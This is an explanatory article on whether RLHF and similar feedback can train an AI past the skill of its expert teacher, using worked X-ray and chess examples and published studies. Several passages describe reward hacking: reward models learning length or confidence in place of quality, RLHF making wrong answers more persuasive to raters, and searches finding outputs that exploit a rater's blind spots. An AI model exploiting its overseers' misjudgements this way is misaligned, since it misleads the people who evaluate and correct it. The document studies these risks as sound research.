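# Can an AI assistant trained on an expert's feedback become better than the expert?

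## The claim that feedback cannot take an AI past its expert

An AI assistant is a computer program that drafts text, answers questions or carries out tasks when a person asks. Most now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on feedback from people, who show it how to do a task, say which of its answers they prefer, or correct its mistakes. For specialised work, these people may be doctors, lawyers, programmers or mathematicians.

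Researchers disagree about whether such a model can become better than the people who teach it. A common argument, the ceiling claim, holds that it cannot. In its plainest form it runs:

Premise 1: The AI's only source of improvement is the expert's feedback.

Premise 2: Feedback carries only what the expert knows.

Conclusion: The AI ends at or below the expert's level of competence.

"Expert" here means whoever gives the feedback, however good or bad they are at the task. In many experiments, another AI model gives the feedback instead of a person.

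The argument is ambiguous because "knows" in Premise 2 covers two abilities: producing skill, which is how well the expert does the task unaided, and judging skill, which is how well she tells good answers from bad ones. Many people who can't play the violin can still pick the better of two performances. If feedback conveys the expert's judging skill but the conclusion is about her producing skill, the conclusion does not follow. It also does not follow if the AI already had abilities the expert lacks before she gave any feedback.

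### How a doctor's feedback reaches the model

Suppose a hospital doctor supervises an AI that drafts reports on chest X-rays. She can demonstrate the task by writing a report herself, and the AI learns to write similar ones. She can compare two of the AI's drafts on the same X-ray and mark the better one. Or she can correct a draft, for instance by deleting "lungs clear" and adding that there is a small shadow near the top of the left lung. She might also write a sentence explaining why the draft was wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for this kind of training, proposed natural language as a more efficient form of feedback, if developers can learn to translate people's remarks into the rigid format that the training data requires.

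A demonstration is no better than the report the doctor can write. To compare two drafts, she only has to recognise the better one, which may be better than anything she would have written. A correction takes both skills, since she must notice the shadow missing from the draft and then describe it properly. Comparisons are quick to make, but each provides very little information because it records which draft the doctor preferred and not why.

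The best-known way of turning comparisons into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps, which developers repeat in practice. The model first generates examples, here pairs of draft reports, and the doctor states her preferences, with some random noise from lapses of attention and the like. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. It gives each report x a score r(x), and in the usual set-up the predicted probability that the doctor prefers report A to report B is

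1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and about 0.88 with a lead of two points. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the doctor's recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the language model writes new reports, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) makes the language model more likely to write reports that score well. A penalty commonly keeps the language model from changing too much.

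The doctor takes no part in that last step. The AI may write a million reports that she never sees, and some of them may be better than her best work if the reward model has captured what she values in a report. Casper and colleagues say RLHF is appealing because people find it easier to identify good behaviour than to demonstrate it. But if the drafts she prefers happen to be longer, the reward model may reward length instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the method's limitations that current systems often learn what correlates with human feedback and miss what causes it. An AI trained that way could write much worse reports than the doctor even if her judgement were perfect.

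RLHF also starts from a model that has already been through pretraining, the initial training on web text and other writing. For the report-writing AI, that text may have included textbooks and case reports on diseases the doctor has never met. In *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's capacity, the information and skills it has internalised, from its capability, how well it performs. They argue that alignment largely closes the gap between the two by drawing out latent abilities. The doctor's ratings would then trigger the improvement but not supply the knowledge behind it, which she might not have herself. Kim and colleagues also claim that a model that had mastered all human data would far exceed a human in capacity. However, this is a position paper that argues the point from scaling laws, the regularities that link larger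 models and more data to better performance. It does not measure what any particular model knows that its supervisors don't.

Real training recipes depart from Premise 1 in another way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training that starts with thousands of conversational examples of reasoning, continues with reinforcement learning and a round of fine-tuning, and only then adds a stage of reinforcement learning to fit human preferences. Read strictly, the ceiling claim applies to one component of a system trained this way.

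### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton object to human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an AI's action without measuring its consequences. They write that relying on such judgements "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the expert undervalues.

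Silver and Sutton say there is "usually" a ceiling, and they place it at what the rater can appreciate, which depends on her skill at judging. The passage does not rule out an AI that writes better reports than the doctor, as long as she can see that they are better. Silver and Sutton also don't want to remove people from the process. They call for grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the consequences of an action, and they count some human reports among these. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who approves the recipe beforehand does not. For the X-ray reports, a grounded reward would come from what a biopsy later found.

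They also suggest that an AI that learned only from the thoughts and expert answers of 300 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and one from 1,000 years ago in theistic terms. More answers from the same period would not have corrected either AI. Such errors are systematic, meaning the expert makes them in the same direction every time, so more feedback does not average them out.

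*NL-PAC* (2026) proves a simple version of this point. Suppose two rules for reading X-rays disagree on 10 per cent of cases, and the feedback is the same whichever rule is right. Then no learner can guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent, however many examples it sees. A learner that picks one of the rules by tossing a coin has an error rate of exactly 5 per cent on average. The paper is about supervision by language models, but this part of the reasoning holds for any teacher whose feedback would be the same under either rule.

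Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a theoretical preprint, treats the human as a communication channel of limited capacity. What the person wants becomes an internal judgement, and the judgement becomes an observable signal. Neither stage can add information about the original want, so the signal conveys at most what the narrower stage lets through. If the AI has to single out one of M possible targets, and the channel conveys at most C units of information about the right one, then its average loss is at least

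(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M),

where a right choice costs at most ε and a wrong one at least ε + Δ. With 1,024 targets, a channel of 4 bits, and a loss of 0 for a right choice and 1 for a wrong one, the AI goes wrong at least half the time. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, hence Cao's conclusion that extra labels alone cannot cross the bound.

This is probably the closest thing to a proof of the ceiling claim, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The assumptions are that all M targets are equally likely and that the context gives no hint as to which is correct, which excludes anything pretraining might have supplied. The bound also limits how well an AI can find out what people want, not how skilful it can become at providing it.

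Casper and colleagues tie the limit to the difficulty of the task. They divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which cannot be fully solved without a different method. They count raters' carelessness as tractable but people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks well as fundamental, and they expect the latter problem to be worst with superhuman models. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. This is good evidence that people judge such summaries poorly, but it does not show whether a model trained on their judgements would write better or worse summaries than they would.

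Other papers tend to present the claim only as a possibility. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, write that reward models trained on human preferences "may then be bottlenecked by human performance level", a phrase that could refer to either skill. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) raises the same concern in terms of evaluators' cognitive limits. Both papers use the claim to motivate models that grade their own answers, and neither sets out to test it.

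In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) criticize one-way adaptation, in which the AI changes to suit the human but the human does not change. They say RLHF assumes that human preferences are optimal or nearly so, that these preferences are stable and coherent enough to serve as a target, and that success means conforming to human cognitive constraints. They write that these assumptions "potentially impose severe limitations", which is a much weaker claim than that feedback cannot take an AI past its expert. RLHF also probably does not need all three assumptions. A developer can use a doctor's preferences while believing they are flawed, because no better signal is available. Li and Song propose that the human and the AI both adapt, and they test this idea mainly with a simulated human.

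### The opposite view

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, that AI systems working without people "face an inherent ceiling", because pretraining limits what they know and discussion among them only recombines that knowledge. Their system, HILA, learns when to hand a problem to an expert and then trains on the expert's solution, though in the main experiments the language model GPT-4o-mini served as the expert.

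The two positions conflict less than they seem to. They share the premise that a closed system cannot learn anything that isn't already somewhere inside it, but they differ over which system is closed. HILA is meant for an AI that knows less than its expert. A doctor who recognises a disease the AI has never come across can improve its reports, but it doesn't follow that she can raise it above her own level. Silver and Sutton are worried about what happens once the AI has caught up with the expert.

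Researchers disagree, however, about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new. Yang, Cao and colleagues hold that on its own it improves how a model uses its existing skills but adds no fundamentally new ones. Silver and Sutton expect it to produce new knowledge. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof checker. AlphaProof supports their view, at least for tasks where answers can be checked automatically. HILA offers little evidence for the opposing view, because it uses reinforcement learning only to train the choice between endorsing an existing answer, writing a new one and asking the expert.

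### Three meanings of "better than the expert"

The claim that an AI has overtaken the doctor could mean that, given the same X-rays, its reports contain fewer errors than those she writes unaided. Training on her comparisons of reports could in principle take an AI that far, since she only has to recognise the better report when she sees it.

It could also mean that the AI has better judgement than she does, so that when they disagree about which report is right, the AI is right more often. This is much harder to achieve with her feedback alone, because her feedback misleads the AI whenever she is wrong. Some of her errors do no harm, however, because a comparison requires only the difference between two scores to be accurate, as Kim and colleagues point out. A doctor who overrates every report by the same amount still ranks them correctly, but if she overrates only those that sound confident,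 she can rank a wrong report above a right one.

Or it could mean that the AI beats the team, so that its reports are more accurate when the doctor leaves them alone than when she works on them with it. Synergy is the reverse, where the two together do better than either does alone, and Li and Song include a comparison of this kind in one of their scores. A doctor may well do better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone, which is a useful gain for her but not synergy.

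### What a fair test has to measure

To test the claim that feedback cannot take an AI past its expert, researchers could use a few hundred X-rays that neither the doctor nor the AI has seen. The doctor reports on them without help, which sets the level the AI has to pass. The AI reports on them twice, before and after training on her feedback. Without the first set of AI reports, researchers may credit her teaching with knowledge that came from pretraining, and an AI that was better than her all along will seem to refute the claim. Someone then scores all three sets of reports against outcomes that the doctor did not supply, such as biopsy results and follow-up scans. Biopsies alone would not be enough, since doctors order them mainly when a scan already looks suspicious, and they reveal little about shadows that everyone missed.

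The outside score is the hardest of these to obtain, but the test does not work without it. If the doctor marks the reports herself, the AI loses a point whenever it is right and she is wrong, so it can never appear to surpass her judgement. It may also gain points for reports that merely please her. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) similarly argues that an AI judge that sees only part of a piece of work cannot certify an improvement in the rest. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods that rely less and less on people, Yang, Fu and colleagues also measure a model's capability separately from the fidelity of its feedback. They warn that models and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

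Those four measurements are enough to compare the AI with the doctor's unaided work. To compare it with her judgement, researchers must also show her pairs of reports and count how often she picks the one the outcome confirms. To look for synergy, they also need reports that she and the AI have written together.

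## When the claim holds, worked through with numbers

How much an expert's mistakes hold an AI back depends on whether she makes the same ones every time. The examples below use invented doctors and numbers. In the first two, an AI learns to answer yes-or-no questions about X-rays only from a doctor's labels.

### Mistakes that average out

Suppose the doctor answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly, and her mistakes are lapses that are equally likely on any question. She labels each X-ray five times without remembering her earlier answers, and the AI goes with the majority. It is right whenever at least three of the five labels are right, which has probability

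10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837.

The AI is now right 83.7 per cent of the time, although it has learned only from a doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time. With eleven labels per X-ray it would be right about 92 per cent of the time, and with enough labels its accuracy would get as close to 100 per cent as its developers wanted.

Having a doctor label every case five times would be impractical, but a neural network can also pool labels across similar cases. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits after changing 80 per cent of the training labels to a wrong digit chosen at random. The network misread only 8.23 per cent of new digits. It could still learn the right digit because, among images of any given digit, 20 per cent of the labels were correct, while each of the nine wrong digits got only about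 9 per cent. Guan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's accuracy does not limit the network, provided the teacher's errors are random.

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) proves a related result about a teacher model trained on partly wrong labels. The teacher is wrong as often as the labels are, but for a certain range of error rates, a student model trained on the teacher's outputs is always right.

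Real experts make random mistakes. Guan and colleagues report that doctors grading eye photographs for diabetic damage agreed with their own earlier grade only 70.7 per cent of the time, and with one another 55.4 per cent of the time. A doctor who gives the same photograph two different grades must be wrong at least once. These figures don't measure how often she gives it the same wrong grade twice.

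### Mistakes that repeat

Now take a second doctor who also scores 70 per cent. On a fifth of the questions she is always wrong, perhaps because she learned a rule that later research overturned, and on the rest she is right 87.5 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). More labels remove her lapses but not her outdated rule:

| Labels per question | AI's accuracy, doctor with random lapses | AI's accuracy, doctor with an outdated rule |
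|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

This ceiling is real, and five labels are enough to bring the AI close to it. But it is ten points above the doctor's own accuracy, so even here the ceiling claim in its plain form is false. The claim would hold exactly only if she repeated all of her mistakes. If she were always wrong on the same 30 per cent of questions and always right on the others, an AI that learned only from her would stop at 70 per cent.

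A developer could not easily find the outdated rule by asking the doctor the same questions again, because her answers are less consistent on other questions than on the ones she always gets wrong, where she gives the same answer every time. A developer who took consistency as a sign of reliability would trust her labels on those questions most.

Asking other doctors helps if they have different blind spots, because most will then be right about any given X-ray. It does not help if they all learned the same outdated rule. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a good deal of shared error among AI judges, with a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooling at least six of eight language models. He also proves that a majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if it multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the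 acceptance of right ones. The AI judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

Human raters may share errors for reasons unrelated to their training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions shared by many distressed raters could push their labels in the same direction. A large dataset would then not average out the error, and the reward model could learn it. The argument is mathematical and uses illustrative parameter values, so it shows that this could happen but not how large the effect is.

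### Judging better than one can do

In both examples the doctor supplied the answers herself. Suppose she faces harder cases and, without help, reaches the right diagnosis in 30 per cent of them. She is better at checking diagnoses. She accepts a right one 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent of the time. The AI proposes diagnoses, 30 per cent of which are right.

Of 100 proposals, 30 are right and she accepts 27 of those. The other 70 are wrong and she accepts 7. So 27 of the 34 diagnoses she accepts are right, or about 79 per cent. In general, if a share p of the proposals is right, and she accepts right ones at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the share of accepted proposals that are right is

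t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p)).

The AI needs several attempts at each case to outperform the doctor. With a single proposal, the doctor accepts a correct diagnosis in 27 per cent of cases, slightly fewer than she would have solved alone. Iyengar derives a formula for the accuracy of an AI that makes several proposals and submits one of the accepted ones at random. For this doctor, the formula gives 69 per cent with five proposals, 78 per cent with ten, and at most 79 per cent with more.

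There is some evidence that training an AI on human feedback can make its wrong answers more persuasive to the people rating them. If this led her to accept 30 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, the share of accepted diagnoses that are right would fall to 27 out of 48, or about 56 per cent. That is still nearly twice what she manages alone. Her checking would be worthless only if she accepted wrong diagnoses as often as right ones.

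These figures describe one round of selection, but developers might instead train the AI to imitate the accepted diagnoses, collect new proposals and repeat. Each round would then multiply the odds of a right diagnosis by t / f. For the original doctor this is 9, and the second round would lift the AI's accuracy from 79 to 97 per cent. With the more persuasive wrong diagnoses it is 3, and accuracy would rise from 56 to 79 and then 92 per cent over the second and third rounds. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a simplified model of reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. In that model, wrong answers die out if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and take over if it accepts wrong answers more often.

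This result is very optimistic, and it assumes that the doctor judges each diagnosis afresh. Suppose instead that a tenth of the wrong diagnoses are of a kind she always accepts, and a tenth of the right ones are of a kind she always rejects. The first round still ends at 79 per cent, but her repeated errors again prevent further improvement, because in the second round she accepts every diagnosis that is left.

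*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared the optimistic theory with training runs in which automatic tests checked computer programs and let some faulty ones through. The faulty programs did not take over in any of the three families of runs. Their share declined in one family, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. The researchers leave open whether it would have declined eventually. A flat share is expected if the tests always miss some of the faults, though limited statistical power could also explain it.

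### How much a biased judgement can cost

The three examples have a common form. Let v(a) be the true value of an answer a, and write the expert's judgement of it as

judgement(a) = v(a) + b(a) + noise.

The bias b(a) is the same each time she judges a, and the noise averages to zero. With unlimited judgements the noise disappears, and the AI picks whichever answer has the highest v(a) + b(a). The chosen answer therefore scores at least as well as the best one:

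v(chosen) + b(chosen) ≥ v(best) + b(best).

Rearranging gives the most that the AI can lose by learning from her:

v(best) − v(chosen) ≤ b(chosen) − b(best).

Suppose the best X-ray report is worth 90 points and a more confident-sounding one is worth 80. If the doctor overrates the confident report by 15 points and judges the best one correctly, the AI chooses the confident report and loses 10 points, which is within the bound of 15. If she overrates it by only 5, the AI still chooses the best report and loses nothing.

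The bound depends on neither the noise in the expert's judgements nor her skill at writing reports. Noise slows learning, because the noise in the average of n independent judgements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it sets no ceiling on the AI's performance. Her skill matters only for whether the AI overtakes her. If her own reports are worth 60 points, an AI that loses less than 30 will do better than she does.

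Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a similar condition for an AI that watches someone perform a task of many steps, infers what reward they are after and then pursues that reward itself. The AI is certain to beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance by more than

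m + 2e / (1 − γ),

where e is the largest error in the inferred reward at any step, m measures how far the AI's behaviour departs from the best possible, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. With γ = 0.9, an error of only 0.01 per step can cost 0.2 in total, so small errors add up in long tasks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: an AI may beat a demonstrator who doesn't meet it.

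Their theorem also shows that an AI need not be limited to the demonstrator's level if it uses her demonstrations to work out what she is trying to achieve. Many of the doctor's reports together may reveal her aim, even if none of them achieves it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a robot that takes orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. A robot that always obeys can do no better than her orders, but one that infers her goals from all her orders together, and disobeys any that don't serve those goals, eventually does as well as anyone could. The more erratic the person, the more this robot gains in the end, but the longer it takes to learn.

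Milli and colleagues assume that the person's errors are noise and that the robot's model includes the features of an outcome that could matter to her. When they removed some of those features in simulations, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did not have this effect. Similarly, an AI whose model omits radiation dose would misinterpret the choices of a doctor who selects scans partly to limit it.

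### Why a small average bias can still be costly

The bound depends on the bias of the chosen answer, which may be much larger than the expert's typical bias. Suppose the doctor judges ordinary reports almost perfectly, but one unusual style of report would fool her into adding 40 points. An AI that compares a few drafts will probably not come across that style, but one that searches a million may well find it, because the search favours reports whose errors she overlooks.

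How bad this gets depends on how often extreme misjudgements occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the harm from maximising an imperfect measure of a goal depends strongly on how common very large values are, both of the goal and of the gap between goal and measure. In the worst case, maximising the measure is infinitely bad for the goal. So testing the doctor's judgement on ordinary reports could underestimate the loss.

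### Published theory on biased and inattentive raters

Other theoretical work mostly supports the view that noise slows learning while bias limits how good the AI can get. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) considers an AI that learns from verbal comments and uses a language model to check its guesses against them. If the checker's mistakes cancel out on average, the guarantee on the AI's total loss still holds. If they don't, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, so in the worst case the AI keeps losing something every round.

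*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines a model that repeatedly retrains on its own outputs after a checker has filtered them. In a linear regression setting, the model's estimates converge to the checker's, whether or not those are correct. An unbiased checker therefore leads the model to the correct values. A mildly biased one may improve the model for a while, because filtering removes noise, before progress stalls or reverses. A developer who stopped measuring during the early gains would not notice the bias.

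Inattention is harder to classify. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that the log odds of a rater preferring one answer to another are

default + attention × difference in value.

The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If it works like a bonus added to each answer's score, the reward model learns it as part of the answer's value, so it acts as the bias b. With no default and the same attention to every pair, the only harm from inattention is that more labels are needed. Halving the attention roughly quadruples the number needed to tell which of two similar answers is better. With no attention at all, the labels carry no information about value.

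Uneven attention can do more damage. In one of Xing's examples, report A is worth 2, report B is worth 1 and report C is worth 0. With one choice of numbers, the doctor prefers A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 88 per cent, so the majority is correct for every pair. But a standard reward model has to give each report a single score, and the best-fitting scores put B above A because B's wide margin over C counts for more than A's narrow margin over B. More labels of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

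This is an exception to the division between noise and bias, because the doctor never prefers the worse report on average. The error arises when the reward model turns her comparisons into scores. Xing also proves that comparisons alone generally cannot separate value, attention and default. A larger reward model would not resolve this, because a 50–50 split may mean either that two reports are equally good or that the doctor missed an important difference between them.

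Xing looked for signs of the problem in 15,001 votes on pairs of chatbots from the website Chatbot Arena, covering 32 language models. No single set of scores could account for all the results (p = 0.008), though the misfit was small. He acknowledges that pooling different voters and questions could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence for inattention in particular. His other dataset is more direct but further from AI training. In it, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and their sensitivity to the difference varied sixfold. Their response times revealed something about how large the difference was, but their choices revealed almost nothing. A developer could easily record how long the doctor takes over each comparison.

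Xing's results also qualify Cao's limit, which assumes that a human channel can convey only a fixed total amount of information. Xing instead limits the information in each label, so the total grows with the number of labels as long as the rater pays some attention. Which assumption fits depends on why the rater conveys so little. If a doctor is just hurried, each label she gives will add information, but no number of labels will convey a concept she lacks.

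Removing a bias requires information from outside the biased feedback. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines many comparisons made by an AI judge with a smaller number made by people, and shows that the human comparisons can correct the AI's bias. The method needs fewer human comparisons when the AI judge and the people disagree less. But it treats the human preferences as the truth, so it cannot correct the people's own biases. For the doctor with the outdated rule, biopsy results could provide the outside information.

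### What the calculation leaves out

The bias bound doesn't account for what the AI learned in pretraining. If the AI had read the newer research, it might already be right on the fifth of questions that the doctor always gets wrong. It could then score above 80 per cent if developers let it weigh her labels against that knowledge. Training it only to reproduce her labels could reduce its accuracy to 80 per cent again.

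The bound also assumes that the AI generates good answers for the expert to judge. The expert can only pick the best of the answers the AI considers, which may still be poor. Iyengar looked at a small language model that solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96 per cent of them. The real figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Even a perfect judge could not have picked a right answer for the other 39 per cent. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) therefore derives the loss from both the range of answers the AI generates and the checker's error rates.

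Finally, the calculation assumes that the doctor's bias is fixed. If she looked into a case on which she and the AI disagreed, she might discover that her rule was out of date. If she stopped making half of the mistakes she now makes every time, the ceiling would rise from 80 to 90 per cent. She might also pick up mistakes from the AI, which would lower the ceiling.

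## Models that did better than the people or models that taught them

Learners have outperformed their teachers in experiments since at least 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, about 900 times in all. Controlling the robot's joints by hand through a backflip would have been very hard, so the people who taught it this way probably could not have demonstrated one themselves.

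In 2019, Brown, Goo and Niekum tested a method for outperforming a demonstrator on Atari games. They trained a program to copy a mediocre player, then made the copy worse by mixing in more and more random moves. Because more random moves generally mean worse play, they could rank the resulting rounds without anyone judging them. They fitted a reward model to the ranking and trained a new program to pursue that reward. On several games, the new program surpassed the original player.

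In both experiments the learner practised by itself using a learned reward. Models that only copy people have also done better than the people they copied, though this would seem less likely.

### A chess model trained on weaker players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to play chess by predicting the next character in written records of human games. The records came from Lichess, a chess website that had about a billion games for the period the study used. The models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated 1000 or below, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500.

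The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three strength settings. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they chose moves with almost no randomness. The model capped at 1000 was therefore rated well over 400 points higher than anyone it had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

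The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks among possible continuations. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players make the best move, 30 per cent make one bad move and 30 per cent make another. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly makes the best move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, much like a typical player. The usual way of lowering the temperature to τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the best move's share becomes

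0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 0.90.

At 0.001, the lowest temperature in the study, the model would almost always play the move it gave the highest probability. This amounts to a vote among the players, like the vote among the doctor's repeated labels that removed her lapses.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that copies its teachers perfectly cannot beat the best of them at temperature 1, because it scores the average of their scores. The proof assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in any position. At a low enough temperature, the model can beat its best teacher, provided that always playing the teachers' most popular move would also do so.

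The vote helps most in a few critical positions. Weak players may play sensibly for a while and then make one blunder, and different players blunder in different places. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

The theory fits the experiment only loosely, because after about move 15 nearly every position is new and there are no votes to count. The model must therefore be treating similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues found that its internal representations did group positions by which side was winning.

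Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its teachers were too much alike. A player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes additional random mistakes, so a vote among many such players removes those mistakes and leaves play at about the 1500 level. But players rated 1500 do not resemble players rated 2000 with random mistakes added, presumably because many of them misunderstand the same things, which adding more players of the same kind would not correct.

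To check this, the researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions. The variety fell as the cap rose, as their explanation predicts. But the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur. Three caps are also too few to rule out the alternative explanation that a small model playing without a board cannot get much beyond 1500, no matter who it learns from.

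Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied diversity in a more controlled setting. They invented a world of people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of its facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on these experts' paragraphs. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

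Voting fails if most experts share a misconception, but Abreu and colleagues show that the model can still outperform the experts if they write mainly about what they know. The researchers prove that, with two experts, the model can beat both only if the better expert on a question is generally the one who writes more about it. A lung specialist who writes only about lungs and a heart specialist who writes only about hearts could therefore teach a model that is better overall than either of them.

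The model may also combine facts from different experts. If one expert knows who a woman's teacher was and another knows where that teacher was born, the model may be able to say where the woman's teacher was born, though neither expert could. This is the only mechanism Abreu and colleagues describe that yields an answer no teacher had. Zhang and colleagues say their chess result is not evidence of this kind of novelty, because removing errors does not produce solutions beyond what a human expert could devise.

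Apart from the removal of random slips, these mechanisms need more than one teacher.

### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

A student model can do better than a single flawed teacher if it starts out with abilities of its own. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large language models on answers from much smaller ones. The small models stood in for human experts, and the large ones for future AI more capable than any human.

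They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label a fresh set of questions, mistakes included. Next they fine-tuned the large model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. From the three accuracies they calculated the "performance gap recovered":

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

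A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes didn't hurt the student's performance.

In one small experiment, the task was to recognise objects in photographs. The teacher, an image model from 2012 called AlexNet, was right 56.6 per cent of the time. A newer model got 63.7 per cent when trained on correct labels and 60.7 per cent when trained on AlexNet's, so it recovered

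(60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 0.58.

A second, stronger student reached 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels but could have reached 74.9 per cent with correct ones, so its score was only about 0.42. This was lower than the first student's score because the measure compares each student's result with what that student could have reached with correct labels.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task:

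| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Letting the student trust its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
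| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further text training on the conversations, plus stopping at the best moment: roughly 30–40% |

The student models did better than their teachers in nearly every setting. Recovery was weakest on the last task, training a reward model, which is the closest of the three to how developers actually use human feedback. The improved figure for that task is also partly artificial, because the researchers used correct labels to decide when to stop training. They conclude that plain RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models, and they cannot yet explain why the results for the language tasks and reward modelling differed.

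The method that worked so well on language questions trains the student on a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current best guess, with up to three quarters of the weight on the guess for the largest students. A student that is confident in an answer can therefore keep it when the teacher disagrees. In some cases, such as when the teacher and student were close in size, the method helped little or made results worse.

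### Why the students did not copy every mistake

If a small model always gives the same answer to the same question, its errors are all systematic, and a student that it taught and that had no other knowledge would stay at its level. These students had pretraining, and some of the teacher's errors were hard for them to reproduce. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

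To test how much this mattered, the researchers kept the share of wrong labels the same and changed which labels were wrong. The student did far better than its labels when the errors were random, but only slightly better when it could easily reproduce them. In the most extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to the text of every question, so that the student could copy it. Recovery fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80 per cent to about 5 per cent with the more successful method.

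This is a serious problem for extending the results to human teachers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and future ones may be very good at predicting people's mistakes. An assistant that can predict exactly when the doctor will apply her outdated rule can match her labels perfectly by applying it too. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may be too optimistic for this reason.

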